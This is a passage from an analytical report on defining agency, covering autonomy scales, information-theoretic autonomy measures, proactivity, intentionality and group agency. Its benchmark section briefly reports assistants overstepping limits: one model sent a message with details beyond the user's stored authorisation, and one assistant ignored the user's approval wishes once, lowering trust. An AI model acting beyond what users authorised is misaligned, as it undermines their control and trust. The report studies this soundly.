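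This is convincing for supervision. A developer who adds a confirmation box has changed the user's role without making the program any less able to book a flight. But the scale then describes an arrangement between a program and its user, and a system can rank high on it without being able to do much. If the levels applied to thermostats, a thermostat would rank near the top, since it needs no further input once its owner has chosen a temperature. The essay avoids this result by counting as AI agents only software systems that contain an AI model. A high level also doesn't establish much about risk. As the essay points out, a program that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

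The proposed method of measuring the levels also mixes autonomy with capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the program first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at the observer level. If not, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the program reaches that rate. The least involvement it needs to do so determines its level. Raising the required success rate could therefore move a program down the scale without any change to its design. The method seems better suited to measuring how much help a program needs than how much its designers let it do alone.

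### Three conditions from theoretical biology

Barandiaran and colleagues approach autonomy by asking what a system must be like to do anything by itself. Their three conditions are much more demanding than the versions Wissuchek and Zschech adopted. They illustrate the conditions with a proto-cell, a minimal cell-like system in which a network of chemical reactions produces a membrane that holds the reactions together.

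To be an individual, a system must itself establish the distinction between itself and its surroundings, so a visible edge is not enough. A desk, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The proto-cell doesn't depend on anyone in this way, because its own reactions keep rebuilding the membrane that separates them from the pond. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end. This regress shows that some observers must individuate themselves, but it doesn't obviously show that everything they observe must do so too. A robot might be an agent even though people drew its boundary.

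Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Two simple ways of spelling this out fail. One is to ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still steers. The other is to look for statistical influence, but someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the same cliff differ only for a split second, after which gravity and air resistance govern both. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for changes that the system makes to the terms of the interaction:

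dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third introduces an asymmetry, because the system's state alone changes some of those conditions, p, during an interval T. The diver's muscles take her off the edge, and that one change puts her into free fall. Water that seeps through the proto-cell's membrane by osmosis is a passive exchange, but when the cell pumps ions against their concentration gradient, it changes what the membrane lets through and so satisfies the third equation.

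Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a changing condition and what as an ordinary variable. One engineer could treat a boiler's on-off setting as a condition and conclude that the thermostat has interactional asymmetry, while another could model the same thermostat as having none.

Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a standard of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this requirement, because it cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but they are not actions, because they follow no norm. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's own need, but the mother provides it. For the proto-cell, some concentrations keep the reactions going and others end them, so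 its pumping can go well or badly for the cell regardless of what an observer wants.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if it satisfies two clauses:

1. It is a network of processes, open to its environment and dependent on conditions there. Each process depends on at least one other in the network and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated.
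2. It changes the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of those processes.

A bacterium that swims up a food gradient meets the definition, because its metabolism modulates its swimming, which in turn feeds its metabolism. The definition does well on Carnap's criterion of exactness, since neither clause uses "action", "goal" or "agent". But it is unfinished, because Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how a system can respond to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole, and how to treat a reflex, which helps the organism but may operate independently of the rest of it.

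### Whether only self-maintaining systems are autonomous

These conditions exclude the vacuum cleaner and the booking program, at least as currently built. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system should not count as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside, such as optimising a fixed function. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* quotes a stronger claim, that anything with a metabolism and even a minimal capacity to maintain itself by interacting with its environment "is an autonomous system, and therefore a biological organism".

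The best argument for this restriction concerns where a system's norms come from. If a vacuum cleaner misses a corner, the failure matters to its owner but doesn't affect how the machine runs. A bacterium that swims the wrong way for long enough dies. It is therefore natural to say that the bacterium's norm is its own, while the vacuum cleaner's comes from its owner.

Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas, who defend a similar view, deny that anyone can make an artificial system genuinely autonomous. A reply to them, *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents*, calls this answer sound but says its theoretical support needs further explanation, and regards the answer as a simple consequence of the definitions adopted. The point about definitions seems right for any argument that begins by defining autonomy as self-production. Such an argument establishes that robots do not produce themselves,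 which nobody disputed, and leaves open whether self-production should matter when we ask if something acts.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes in an autonomous network need not be chemical. They could be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. A robot might qualify without a metabolism if its habits persisted only through use and it acted to maintain them. Guckelsberger and Salge suggest having artificial systems maximise empowerment, the measure of control from the T-maze example. They see empowerment as a value that comes from the agent's own body and its possibilities for action, and as a way to establish self-producing autonomy. An outside origin cannot by itself disqualify a norm, since evolution settled what bacteria pursue, so a critic would need to do more than point out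 that a designer chose empowerment.

Extending maintenance beyond metabolism can reduce the exactness that made the definition attractive. A hunger striker is plainly acting, but her action damages the processes that keep her alive. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the strike maintains something else, such as her political commitments, since their second clause requires only that some constitutive processes benefit. But if commitments count, it becomes hard to say which behaviour would fail the test.

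No uncontroversial example can refute the claim that autonomy requires self-maintenance. People, cats and bacteria all maintain themselves, and anyone who offers a robot as a counterexample assumes what is in dispute. But the definition here has to cover software and machines as well as organisms, which counts against the requirement. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, offer a way to keep both ideas by distinguishing behavioural from constitutive autonomy. They observe that writers concerned with behaviour tend to play down the differences between artificial and biological agents, while writers concerned with constitution treat them as absolute. A robot can then have behavioural autonomy without constitutive autonomy. The three-property definition needs only the behavioural kind, though constitutive autonomy still helps explain why organisms have norms that are so clearly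 their own.

### Measuring self-determination in bits

Behavioural autonomy still needs a rule that two observers could apply with the same result. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed one, tentatively, in *Autonomy* (2008). Taking the line between system and environment as given, they ask how much a system's present state reveals about its next state once one already knows what the environment has been doing. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give the exact form:

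A_m = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Here Sₙ and Eₙ are the states of the system and the environment at step n, and m is how many earlier states of the environment to include. With m = 0, and with S′ for the next state, the measure becomes

A₀ = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

H is uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an H of 1. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state given only the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known. The difference is how much knowing the system's own present state reduces the uncertainty about its next one.

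Three small systems show how this works. Each has a state of 0 or 1 and receives an input of 0 or 1 from its environment. The present state and the input are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A system that copies its input, such as an indicator light wired to a switch, has S′ = E. The input alone determines the next state, so both terms are 0 and the score is 0 bits.

A bedside lamp with a single push-button takes the exclusive-or of its state and its input, where an input of 1 means that someone has pressed the button. The lamp changes state when the input is 1 and stays as it is when the input is 0. Knowing only the input leaves the next state completely uncertain, since the lamp might have been on or off, so the first term is 1. Knowing the lamp's present state as well removes the uncertainty, so the second term is 0. The score is 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit system.

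A frozen random bit starts at 0 or 1 by chance and never changes. The input gives no information about it and its present state gives complete information, so it also scores 1 bit. This score depends on considering many such bits, some at 0 and some at 1. An observer who watched a single frozen bit and counted its states would find no variation and would calculate 0.

Unpredictability alone is not enough for a high score on this measure. A system that tosses a fresh coin at every step is as unpredictable as any of these systems, but it scores 0 because its present state does not help predict the next one.

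The lamp's behaviour depends on its own state, but a person who can see it can always turn it on or off as she likes. The measure therefore captures one half of autonomy, dependence on the system's own state, better than the other, freedom from outside control. Bertschinger and colleagues note that the measure works well only when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not interact synergetically, that is, do not jointly produce an effect that neither would account for alone. The exclusive-or is a pure case of synergy, and they accept that one cannot credit its result to either the system or the environment.

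Ingel and colleagues separate the lamp from the coin by splitting A₀ into unique information, which the system's state provides and the environment does not, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. The table also includes A* = I(S′; S), a simpler measure that ignores the environment.

| System | A₀ | Unique part | Synergistic part | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
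| Exclusive-or of state and input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen random bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition has some practical use. Ingel and colleagues trained programs by reward, in one case to reproduce a repeating sequence from memory, and then disturbed what the programs observed. Some components correlated strongly with the reward obtained and with how the programs behaved under disturbance. This is some evidence that the measure is fruitful in Carnap's sense, though the evidence is stronger for the components than for the total.

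Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A* when the system has full control over its environment. Suppose the frozen bit operates a signal lamp, and the lamp is its whole environment. Anyone who sees the lamp already knows the bit, so A₀ falls to 0 even though the bit determines both itself and the lamp. A* is still 1. When influence runs in both directions, observed correlations don't show which side caused them. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version for systems whose wiring is known. Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that such measures rely on putting a system into chosen states and observing what follows, instead of waiting for those states to occur.

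Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between memory and the measure. A system that stores only its last two inputs keeps one of them at each step, as a new input comes in and the older one drops out. With m = 0, the system scores 1 bit because its present state reveals the input it will keep. With m = 1, it scores 0 because the observer already knows that input from the environment's history. Albantakis asks whether memory of the environment should count towards autonomy or be discounted, and choosing m is one way to answer. Discounting it entirely would understate the booking program's autonomy, because remembering fares the traveller has never seen is much of what makes its next search its own.

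The measure also depends on where one observes the system. Albantakis points out that quantities calculated from observed activity vary with the task and are not intrinsic to the agent. The same vacuum cleaner could score differently in an empty room than in a cluttered flat, so scores are comparable only if the conditions match.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would not identify agents. Albantakis treats self-determination, closure from the environment and agency as separate aspects of autonomy, where agency concerns whether internal mechanisms determine a system's actions. The coin under glass has the maximum score for self-determination and is completely closed, since nothing in the environment affects its next state, but it has no agency in this sense because it takes no actions.

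## Making proactivity precise

Wooldridge and Jennings include both having a goal and taking the initiative in pro-activeness, but either can occur without the other. A thermostat has a purpose of sorts but takes no initiative, and a sleeper who turns over starts a movement without aiming at anything. This report uses "proactivity" to mean only taking the initiative, because intentionality already covers having a goal. If both properties required a goal, a system without one would fail two conditions for the same reason.

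Separating initiative from goal-directedness departs from ordinary speech, in which a proactive colleague sees a problem coming and deals with it. It also departs from the 1995 wording, which ties the initiative to the goal. Once they are separate conditions, a system could meet them with unrelated behaviours. A thermostat could, for example, have a display that changes its background picture whenever the thermostat's own circuits produce a certain random number. The display would show a sort of initiative, but the only behaviour with a goal would be switching the heating, which involves no initiative. The definition can exclude this device by requiring all three properties of the same course of action.

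Research on AI assistants has tended to add conditions to the definition of proactivity. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anticipatory behaviour intended to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The paper combines the 1995 idea with earlier work on personal assistants. Its definition suits a product that exists to help someone, but a definition that covers animals can't require a user, because a stray cat that goes hunting before it is hungry doesn't have one.

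### Three readings of "initiative"

The simplest reading of proactivity, and the one used so far, is that a system acts without a present outside trigger. A program that backs up a disk at two o'clock every night is a counterexample. It starts by its own clock, without any event outside the computer, but whoever wrote the schedule had already decided whether and when it would run. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Proactive Service Agents* about a timer set by its user, which starts an interaction without making a proactive decision. Treating the operating system's clock as a trigger outside the program doesn't remove the problem, because a programmer could then make the program count as proactive by moving the clock inside it, without changing what it does.

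Proactivity can also be read as acting on a predicted state instead of a present one. This reading excludes the backup program, which predicts nothing, but it includes a robot that catches a ball by moving its hand to where the ball is going to be, even though the robot moves only when someone throws. The reading can also exclude too much, since a cat may get up and explore a room without predicting what it will find there. Prediction seems more useful for choosing well than for identifying initiative. In *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), for example, a retail assistant forecasts the result of each of five possible interventions, one of which is to hold back. The forecasts help it choose an intervention, but they don't explain what led it to make a choice at that moment.

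The remaining reading is that a proactive system opens a course of action nobody asked for. This is natural for assistants, but nobody asks a cat for anything, so its flinch at a loud noise would count as much as its decision to go out. Tang and colleagues give a more careful version, in which an action is proactive relative to an instruction if it meets four conditions:

- the system introduces something that the instruction does not entail, such as a new subgoal or a time to act;
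- it could have stayed silent, simply completed the task or done something else;
- it chooses on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the environment and the consequences;
- its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task.

Requiring beliefs rules out the flinch, but it also introduces a strong form of intentionality, and the last condition brings the user back into the definition.

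The backup program and the ball-catching robot fall short because something other than the system determines when they start. This suggests a working rule that a course of action is proactive if the system itself determines, at the time, whether or when it begins. The system does so if the start depends on its present state and would change if the relevant facts changed, and if no fixed response to an outside event or fixed hour has already determined it. An outside event can prompt a proactive action as long as it doesn't dictate it. The email about an accepted paper made the 1995 travel assistant a slightly awkward example, but it doesn't stop the assistant's action from being proactive if the program might have waited a week or done nothing.

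### Moving the schedule

A heating system shows how to apply the rule. A house is at 16 °C, warms by 2 °C an hour and should be at 20 °C when people arrive at 18:00. A reactive controller switches the boiler on when they arrive, and the house reaches 20 °C at 20:00, two hours late. A predictive controller calculates its start:

start = arrival − (target temperature − present temperature) / warming rate

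That gives a start time of 18:00 minus 4/2 hours, or 16:00. A timer set to 16:00 would start the boiler at the same moment, so nobody watching the boiler that afternoon could tell whether the timer or the predictive controller was running it.

Now suppose the arrival moves to 19:00 and someone updates the household calendar. The predictive controller starts at 17:00. The timer still starts at 16:00 and has the house warm an hour too early. A slightly better device, which starts two hours before the calendar entry, would also move to 17:00. To tell this device from the predictive controller, we have to change something else, such as the temperature of the house. The table gives each device's starting time, assuming the house keeps its temperature until the boiler comes on.

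| Conditions | Reactive | Timer | Two hours before arrival | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C, arrival at 18:00 | 18:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| 16 °C, arrival at 19:00 | 19:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| 14 °C, arrival at 18:00 | 18:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 | 15:00 |

The test is to find a later event that gives the system a reason to act, check that the system starts before that event, then move the event and see whether the start moves too. Checking for the early start is essential because the reactive controller's start also moves by an hour when the arrival does. The start must also move without anyone resetting it by hand, because an owner who changes the timer to 17:00 has made the prediction instead of the system.

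The predictive controller passes the test with one line of arithmetic, so passing requires very little intelligence. Its initiative is also limited to deciding when to heat, since the occupants have already asked for a warm house. The test can't be applied to initiative that isn't directed at a later event, as when the cat explores a room, because there is no event to move. Passing is good evidence of proactivity, but a system that doesn't pass may still be proactive.

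Earlier, the lawn sprinkler on a timer seemed to require adding reactivity to the list, but under the working rule it fails on proactivity because its owner set it for six o'clock in advance. The geyser may still pass, because it would erupt sooner over hotter rock, so the definition still needs intentionality to exclude it.

### Prompts, long tasks and monitoring

A language model that answers a single prompt behaves like the reactive heating controller. If the prompt comes an hour later, so does the answer. The answer can still show some initiative. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the example of an agent that sends a report as instructed and also points out a scheduling conflict. Only pointing out the conflict is proactive, because the agent was told to send the report. For Tang and colleagues, even a clarifying question can be proactive if it affects what the system does next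 and no protocol required it. Proactivity is therefore a property of particular behaviours, and calling a whole system proactive is shorthand for saying that some of its behaviour is.

A system that works for hours on an assigned goal is easier to mistake for a proactive one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies most such systems as more reactive than proactive because a request, an event, a schedule or a tool result starts them, even if the work that follows is elaborate. Tang and colleagues agree that complex planning alone does not shift the initiative from the user to the system.

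This seems right about the start of the job but may not hold for the middle. Suppose a coding agent, three hours into fixing a bug, finds that the project's tests are out of date and begins to repair them. Neither the request nor the latest tool result determined that it would do this. By contrast, when it chooses which file to read next, it is only carrying out the request. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting new subgoals but not search paths or implementation details. The distinction is hard to apply to a vague instruction such as "improve this program", which could entail almost anything.

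The clearest candidate for proactivity is a system that monitors a situation and decides when to speak. *APM-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that watch a continuous video from the user's point of view. At the end of each interval, the model receives a prompt to return "SILENT" or "INTERVENE", and to intervene only if a response would be useful and actionable at that point. The prompt arrives whatever the video shows and leaves the model to decide whether to speak, even though answering a prompt every time looks reactive.

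*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes a regular tick, which only starts the system's evaluation, from a trigger, which produces the behaviour directly. The assistant's prompt is a tick, while the backup program's clock is a trigger. Whether a system counts as proactive also depends on where we draw its boundary. The model alone responds to prompts, but the model together with the loop that prompts it can start a conversation that nobody requested.

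### Deciding to hold back

The distinction between ticks and triggers is part of a theory of proactive agency that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* set out in September 2026. The theory addresses the "activation problem" of whether a system should do anything now, when it should do it, and in what mode, such as asking, reminding or waiting.

It begins with standing intent, meaning commitments that persist while nothing is happening, such as an assistant's commitment to protect its user's deadlines. Each commitment has a target, a priority, conditions for keeping and ending it, and a set of permitted behaviours. A commitment may stay inactive for months.

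As the situation changes, the system appraises its significance. It considers how urgent the matter is, what harm could come of doing nothing, how risky or irreversible an action would be, what an interruption would cost and how uncertain the evidence is. The appraisal gives each relevant commitment *i* a degree of readiness, λᵢ, which the system compares with a threshold, ϑ:

λᵢ > ϑ

The threshold rises when acting would be risky or intrusive, or when the evidence is poor, and it falls in an emergency. If several commitments pass the threshold, the system compares how strongly the situation calls for each, weighted by priority, and acts on one of them. This behaviour is proactive if no current instruction prompted it. A current instruction must come from someone with authority over the system and tell it to act now, so a standing rule that authorises later behaviour does not count as one.

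In one example, an assistant overhears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday. Nobody has told the assistant to act, but the remark is relevant to its commitment to protect the user's obligations. It records the deadline, sees that Friday is full, schedules time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. This fits the working rule well, since the remark prompted the assistant to act but did not determine what it did. The theory is stricter than the heating test, though. It excludes the thermostat because a thermostat has a fixed threshold and does not assess the situation, and it would probably exclude the predictive heating controller for similar reasons.

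When a commitment clears the threshold, the system has to decide what to do, and its options always include waiting, monitoring and doing nothing. The assistant in the example waits for a break in the conversation before telling its user about the new plan. Under the theory, this is deliberate restraint, which differs from the silence of a system in which no commitment cleared the threshold. The system's internal record shows which occurred, but an observer without access to that record can't tell them apart.

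Restraint can arguably count as proactive, because the initiative lies in considering, without being asked, whether to act, and then deciding. A night nurse who looks in on a patient and decides to let him sleep has taken as much initiative as one who decides to wake him. But anyone could describe an inert system as constantly choosing not to act. In the heating example, if the family cancels its visit, the predictive controller leaves the boiler off, and so does a controller with a cut wire. If the visit goes back in the calendar, only the working controller starts the boiler. Restraint is therefore evidence of proactivity only in a system that would have acted if the facts had been different, and we have to see it act on some occasions to know that.

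The theory has some drawbacks as a definition. It specifies what readiness and the threshold depend on but not how to calculate them, and it is presented without experiments, so two observers could still disagree about a case. It also makes readiness a property of commitments, so adopting it unchanged would again count goals twice. And because it defines proactive behaviour partly by the absence of instructions, anything an uninstructed agent does that clears the threshold is proactive. Applied to a wild animal, the definition would distinguish reflexes from appraised behaviour, but not responding from taking the initiative.

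### Testing proactive assistants

Benchmarks of proactive assistance test how well models choose between acting and holding back. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios set in the simulated email, calendars, chats, files and databases of 50 fictional people. Each involves a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional opportunity. At a given point, the model sees the events so far, may search for evidence, and then returns one response or takes no action. The response might be a reminder, a draft or an action such as sending a message.

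Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with one verdict per response. They accepted a response if it gave useful, well-grounded help at the right time and within the right limits, and accepted inaction where restraint was warranted. They accepted 72.88% of responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 30.38% from the worst, GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 3,575 responses they rejected, 61.20% were premature or went too far. In one case, the user's stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 had retrieved this restriction but added a name, a location and a request, and the annotator judged the message excessive.

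Models that took more initiative were not reliably more helpful. Qwen3.8-27B held back in only 0.38% of its responses and never wrongly stayed inactive, but annotators accepted just 55.13% of what it did. Pei and colleagues also compared two Gemini models in 623 situations that both had faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervention rate was 28.89 percentage points higher than 3.8 Flash's. Its rate of accepted interventions was 5.94 points higher, but its rate of accepted restraint was 20.71 points lower, so its overall acceptability was 14.77 points lower.

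Some evidence also suggests that restraint can follow from investigation. When Gemini 3.8 Flash held back and the annotators agreed, it had used an average of 16.74 commands, compared with 14.65 for its accepted interventions. The two groups come from different points in the scenarios, so the gap itself means little, but the model had clearly done some work before holding back.

HALO measures whether people approve of a model's initiative, not whether the model has any, so a model that constantly interrupts is proactive but scores badly. The benchmark also sets when the model responds and resets the environment each time, so it doesn't test how a system waits over a long period. One could adapt its scenarios to the heating test by moving a deadline and checking whether the model's reminder moves with it. Pei and colleagues note that the approval ratings came from annotators with broadly similar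 backgrounds, and that a borderline response may be useful to one person and intrusive to another.

Scores on any such benchmark depend on the mix of cases. *ProAct* (2026) includes a test with 40 scripted cases, of which 30 call for action and 10 are traps where the system should stay silent. A system that always intervened would be right about whether to speak in three quarters of the cases, and without the traps it would be right in all of them.

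Oh and colleagues tested behaviour over longer periods in Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. A simulated user gives feedback, later events depend on what the agent has done, and some opportunities need no action because they have passed or someone has already dealt with them. They tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for finding and doing useful work, 65.1 out of 100. It put urgent work first and deferred competing work correctly 51.7% of the time, and it went exactly as far as the user wanted 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on deferring work. Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for these main results, but they report that substantial gaps remained when they switched it on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

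The scores for useful work and for timing correlated only weakly, at 0.31. This modestly supports separating initiative from goals, since an agent that is good at getting things done may still be poor at judging when to do them. The support is only modest because the score for useful work also includes spotting needs that the user hasn't mentioned, which is a form of initiative.

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time, but accepted help prepared while they slept 97.8% of the time, even when it needed correcting. They also cared how far an assistant went. In one week-long log, the assistant respected the user's wishes about approval, ignored them once, then respected them again. Average trust started at 4.43 out of 5 and recovered only to 3.43 by the end, although the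 task outcomes were correct throughout.

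## Deciding how much intentionality to require

A geyser fails the three-property definition only because its eruption supposedly isn't directed at anything. One could say the eruption is directed at relieving underground pressure, and it isn't obvious why this is worse than saying a vacuum cleaner's movements are directed at a clean floor. Whether the definition excludes the geyser depends on how much "directed" requires. It could require anything from no mind to conscious experience, and each option counts a different set of things as agents.

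### Being about something and acting on purpose

In philosophy, "intentionality" usually means being about something. Franz Brentano, who revived the term in 1874, thought that all mental states have this feature and nothing else does. A belief that Lisbon is sunny is about Lisbon, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Someone can believe that Lisbon is sunny without doing anything on purpose, but anyone who acts on purpose has an aim, and that aim is about something.

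Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation to AlexNet, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Training produces a pattern of activity that occurs when the picture shows a panda, and leads the network to use that pattern to produce the label "panda". For Dretske, this is enough for the pattern to represent pandas. AlexNet therefore has a state that is about something, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal. The three-property list requires the system's *behaviour* to be directed at something, so a definition of agency that required only states about something would require the wrong kind of intentionality.

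"Intention" is ambiguous too. John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is part of the action itself. A woman who decides on Monday to phone her sister on Friday has a prior intention. If she brushes a fly off her arm, she does it on purpose but without planning it. Requiring prior intentions for agency would exclude much of what people do.

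### Directedness without a mind

In *Toward a general model of agency*, Martinelli (2023) develops Searle's distinction into a definition of agency as "autonomous directedness". Directedness in this sense requires neither a mind nor a purpose, so the definition can cover plants, mobs, institutions, ecosystems and AI systems as well as people and animals. Its main attraction is that it doesn't set the abilities of a healthy human adult as a standard that everything else fails to meet.

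Requiring only a definite direction could let in too much, since people say that landslides kill and trees fall, and both go in a definite direction. Martinelli replies that only a few such expressions are literally true. The autonomy requirement presumably excludes the rest, since gravity and the slope determine where a landslide goes. He also divides agents into active, reactive and proactive levels and reserves the highest for human beings, so a plant can be an agent without being the equal of a person.

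This deals with the landslide better than with the geyser. The geyser's own heat and water determine when it erupts, so if relieving pressure counts as a direction, the geyser is both autonomous and directed. The three levels don't help, because they classify things that have already qualified as agents. A defender could deny that the eruption has a direction, but would then need a rule for which results count as directions, and the rule could not mention purposes.

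### A model of the surroundings

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, instead define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in a way that serves its later interactions with them. The model can be as simple as a sorting of incoming data into categories. They also require less normativity than Barandiaran and colleagues, who required a standard by which the system can succeed or fail. For Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, the system only has to use what it has stored in what it does next.

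The definition excludes anything that has no internal structure, or that stores information without organising and using it, such as an exposed photographic plate. Barzegar and colleagues also describe agents that exceed this minimum. In the simplest of these, models feed back into one another. More complex agents use stored patterns to respond to new input, and the most complex can also simulate situations that have never occurred.

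At the other extreme, the definition may count a single electron as an agent. An elementary particle has no parts and so cannot be an agent, but an electron has both a position and a spin, and could in principle sort its interactions by these two features. Barzegar and colleagues accept that an electron that did this and used the result would be an agent. They reconcile this with the rule about parts by making agency relative to a description. An atom is a candidate under a theory that treats it as a collection of particles, but not under one that treats it as a single unit. Similarly, both an ant and its anthill can be agents, depending on the scale.

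Researchers who stress the role of the body in thought object that agents don't carry a copy of the world inside them. Barzegar and colleagues don't require a copy, only some activity in the brain or body that varies with what happens outside. Other critics find the definition too thin. Barzegar and colleagues reply that it can be the bottom level of a hierarchy, with perception and other familiar features added higher up. The physicist Carlo Rovelli uses a weaker notion of agency, which applies to any interacting physical system, but they answer that a notion this weak adds nothing to the idea of interaction.

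That last answer is awkward for their own account, because it isn't clear what calling an electron an agent adds either. The same problem arises with larger objects, such as a piece of iron. A strong magnetic field leaves the iron magnetised in one of two directions, which affects how it responds to the next field. The iron seems to sort, store and use information in the minimal sense, yet hardly anyone would say that it acts. The definition may still be useful for the questions in physics that prompted it, such as what can count as an observer in quantum mechanics.

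Requiring a better model would exclude the iron. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to work out what would happen if it did one thing or another. A flight-booking program that calculates the cost of each itinerary before choosing can do this within a narrow field. A drawback of this stricter condition is that it would probably also exclude a bacterium that swims up a food gradient.

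### Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three ways to predict what something will do. To predict a chess program's next move, one could calculate the electrical state of the computer, work through the program's instructions, or assume the program wants to win and work out what a good player would do. Only the last, the intentional stance, is practical for a human opponent. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, and that no further fact about its internal workings is required.

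The stance can be applied to cats, companies and software without examining their internal workings. It also gives no reason to call the geyser an agent, because assuming that the geyser "wants" to relieve pressure predicts nothing that its temperature and pressure don't already predict. *Agency from a causal perspective* takes a related view, that an agent acts *as if* it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. There are also mathematical versions of the stance.

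Critics charge that the intentional stance makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Yoav Shoham's light switch is not an agent because anyone who knows how it works can describe it more simply without mentioning beliefs. But an engineer who knows every detail of a robot vacuum cleaner may not need to mention its beliefs either. The vacuum cleaner would then be an agent to its owner but not to the engineer, and it would stop being an agent to the owner once she learned how it worked. Even people would not be agents to an observer who could calculate the path of every particle.

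Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can do that. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and lips. They don't see that he could have moved differently, for example by using other words or another telephone, and had the same effect on the market. In all these alternatives he is buying shares. If the Martians cannot describe him as buying shares, they miss a real pattern, however good their physics is. Similarly, the engineer can predict each turn of the vacuum cleaner's wheels, but has to mention the dock to explain what its many routes home have in common.

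This answers the charge about ignorance well, since the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it for prediction. But it leaves open how useful the pattern must be before the system counts as an agent, and two observers could set that threshold differently. The stance also leaves out how a system produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a huge table of sensible conversations. A table of that size could never exist, but the example persuaded many philosophers that having beliefs requires the right kind of internal process.

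### States that do the work of beliefs and desires

Christian List and Philip Pettit provide such a requirement in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They hold that an agent has representational states that depict how things are, has motivational states that specify how things should be, and can act on the two together. It doesn't matter what the states are made of. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Dominic Martin proposed almost the same three elements at a symposium in Montréal in May 2026 and suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people often assume.

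A thermostat seems to meet even this condition, if its bent metal strip counts as a belief that the room is cold and its setting as a desire for warmth. We could exclude it by requiring that a belief-like state can serve more than one goal, since the strip can only close a circuit. The robot vacuum cleaner in *Agency in Humans and AI* learns a map of the room, and a machine with such a map could use it to reach a dusty corner or to find its dock. The booking program can use a stored fare to compare flights or to warn the traveller that she is over budget.

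List and Pettit are best known for applying their account to groups. Suppose three directors agree that their company should recall a product if and only if its fault is both dangerous and common. They vote as follows.

| | Is the fault dangerous? | Is it common? | Should the company recall the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
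| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but a company that always followed the majority would hold that the fault is dangerous and common and that there should be no recall, which contradicts its own rule. It could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and using the results to decide the third. The company would then recall the product, although two of its three directors oppose a recall. List and Pettit conclude from cases like this that a group's attitudes are not simply those of most of its members, and that some groups are agents in their own right.

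The directors do all the thinking, and the company adds only a rule for combining their votes, but that doesn't show that "the company believes" is mere shorthand for the votes and the rule. A person's beliefs also depend on what her neurons do, and we don't usually conclude that she has none. The company's position on how dangerous and frequent the fault is explains the recall, whereas the directors' own views on a recall would have led us to predict the opposite. *Agency in Humans and AI* adds that a corporation can outlive its members, or stay politically neutral when they have strong convictions, and that none of this requires it to have a unified psyche.

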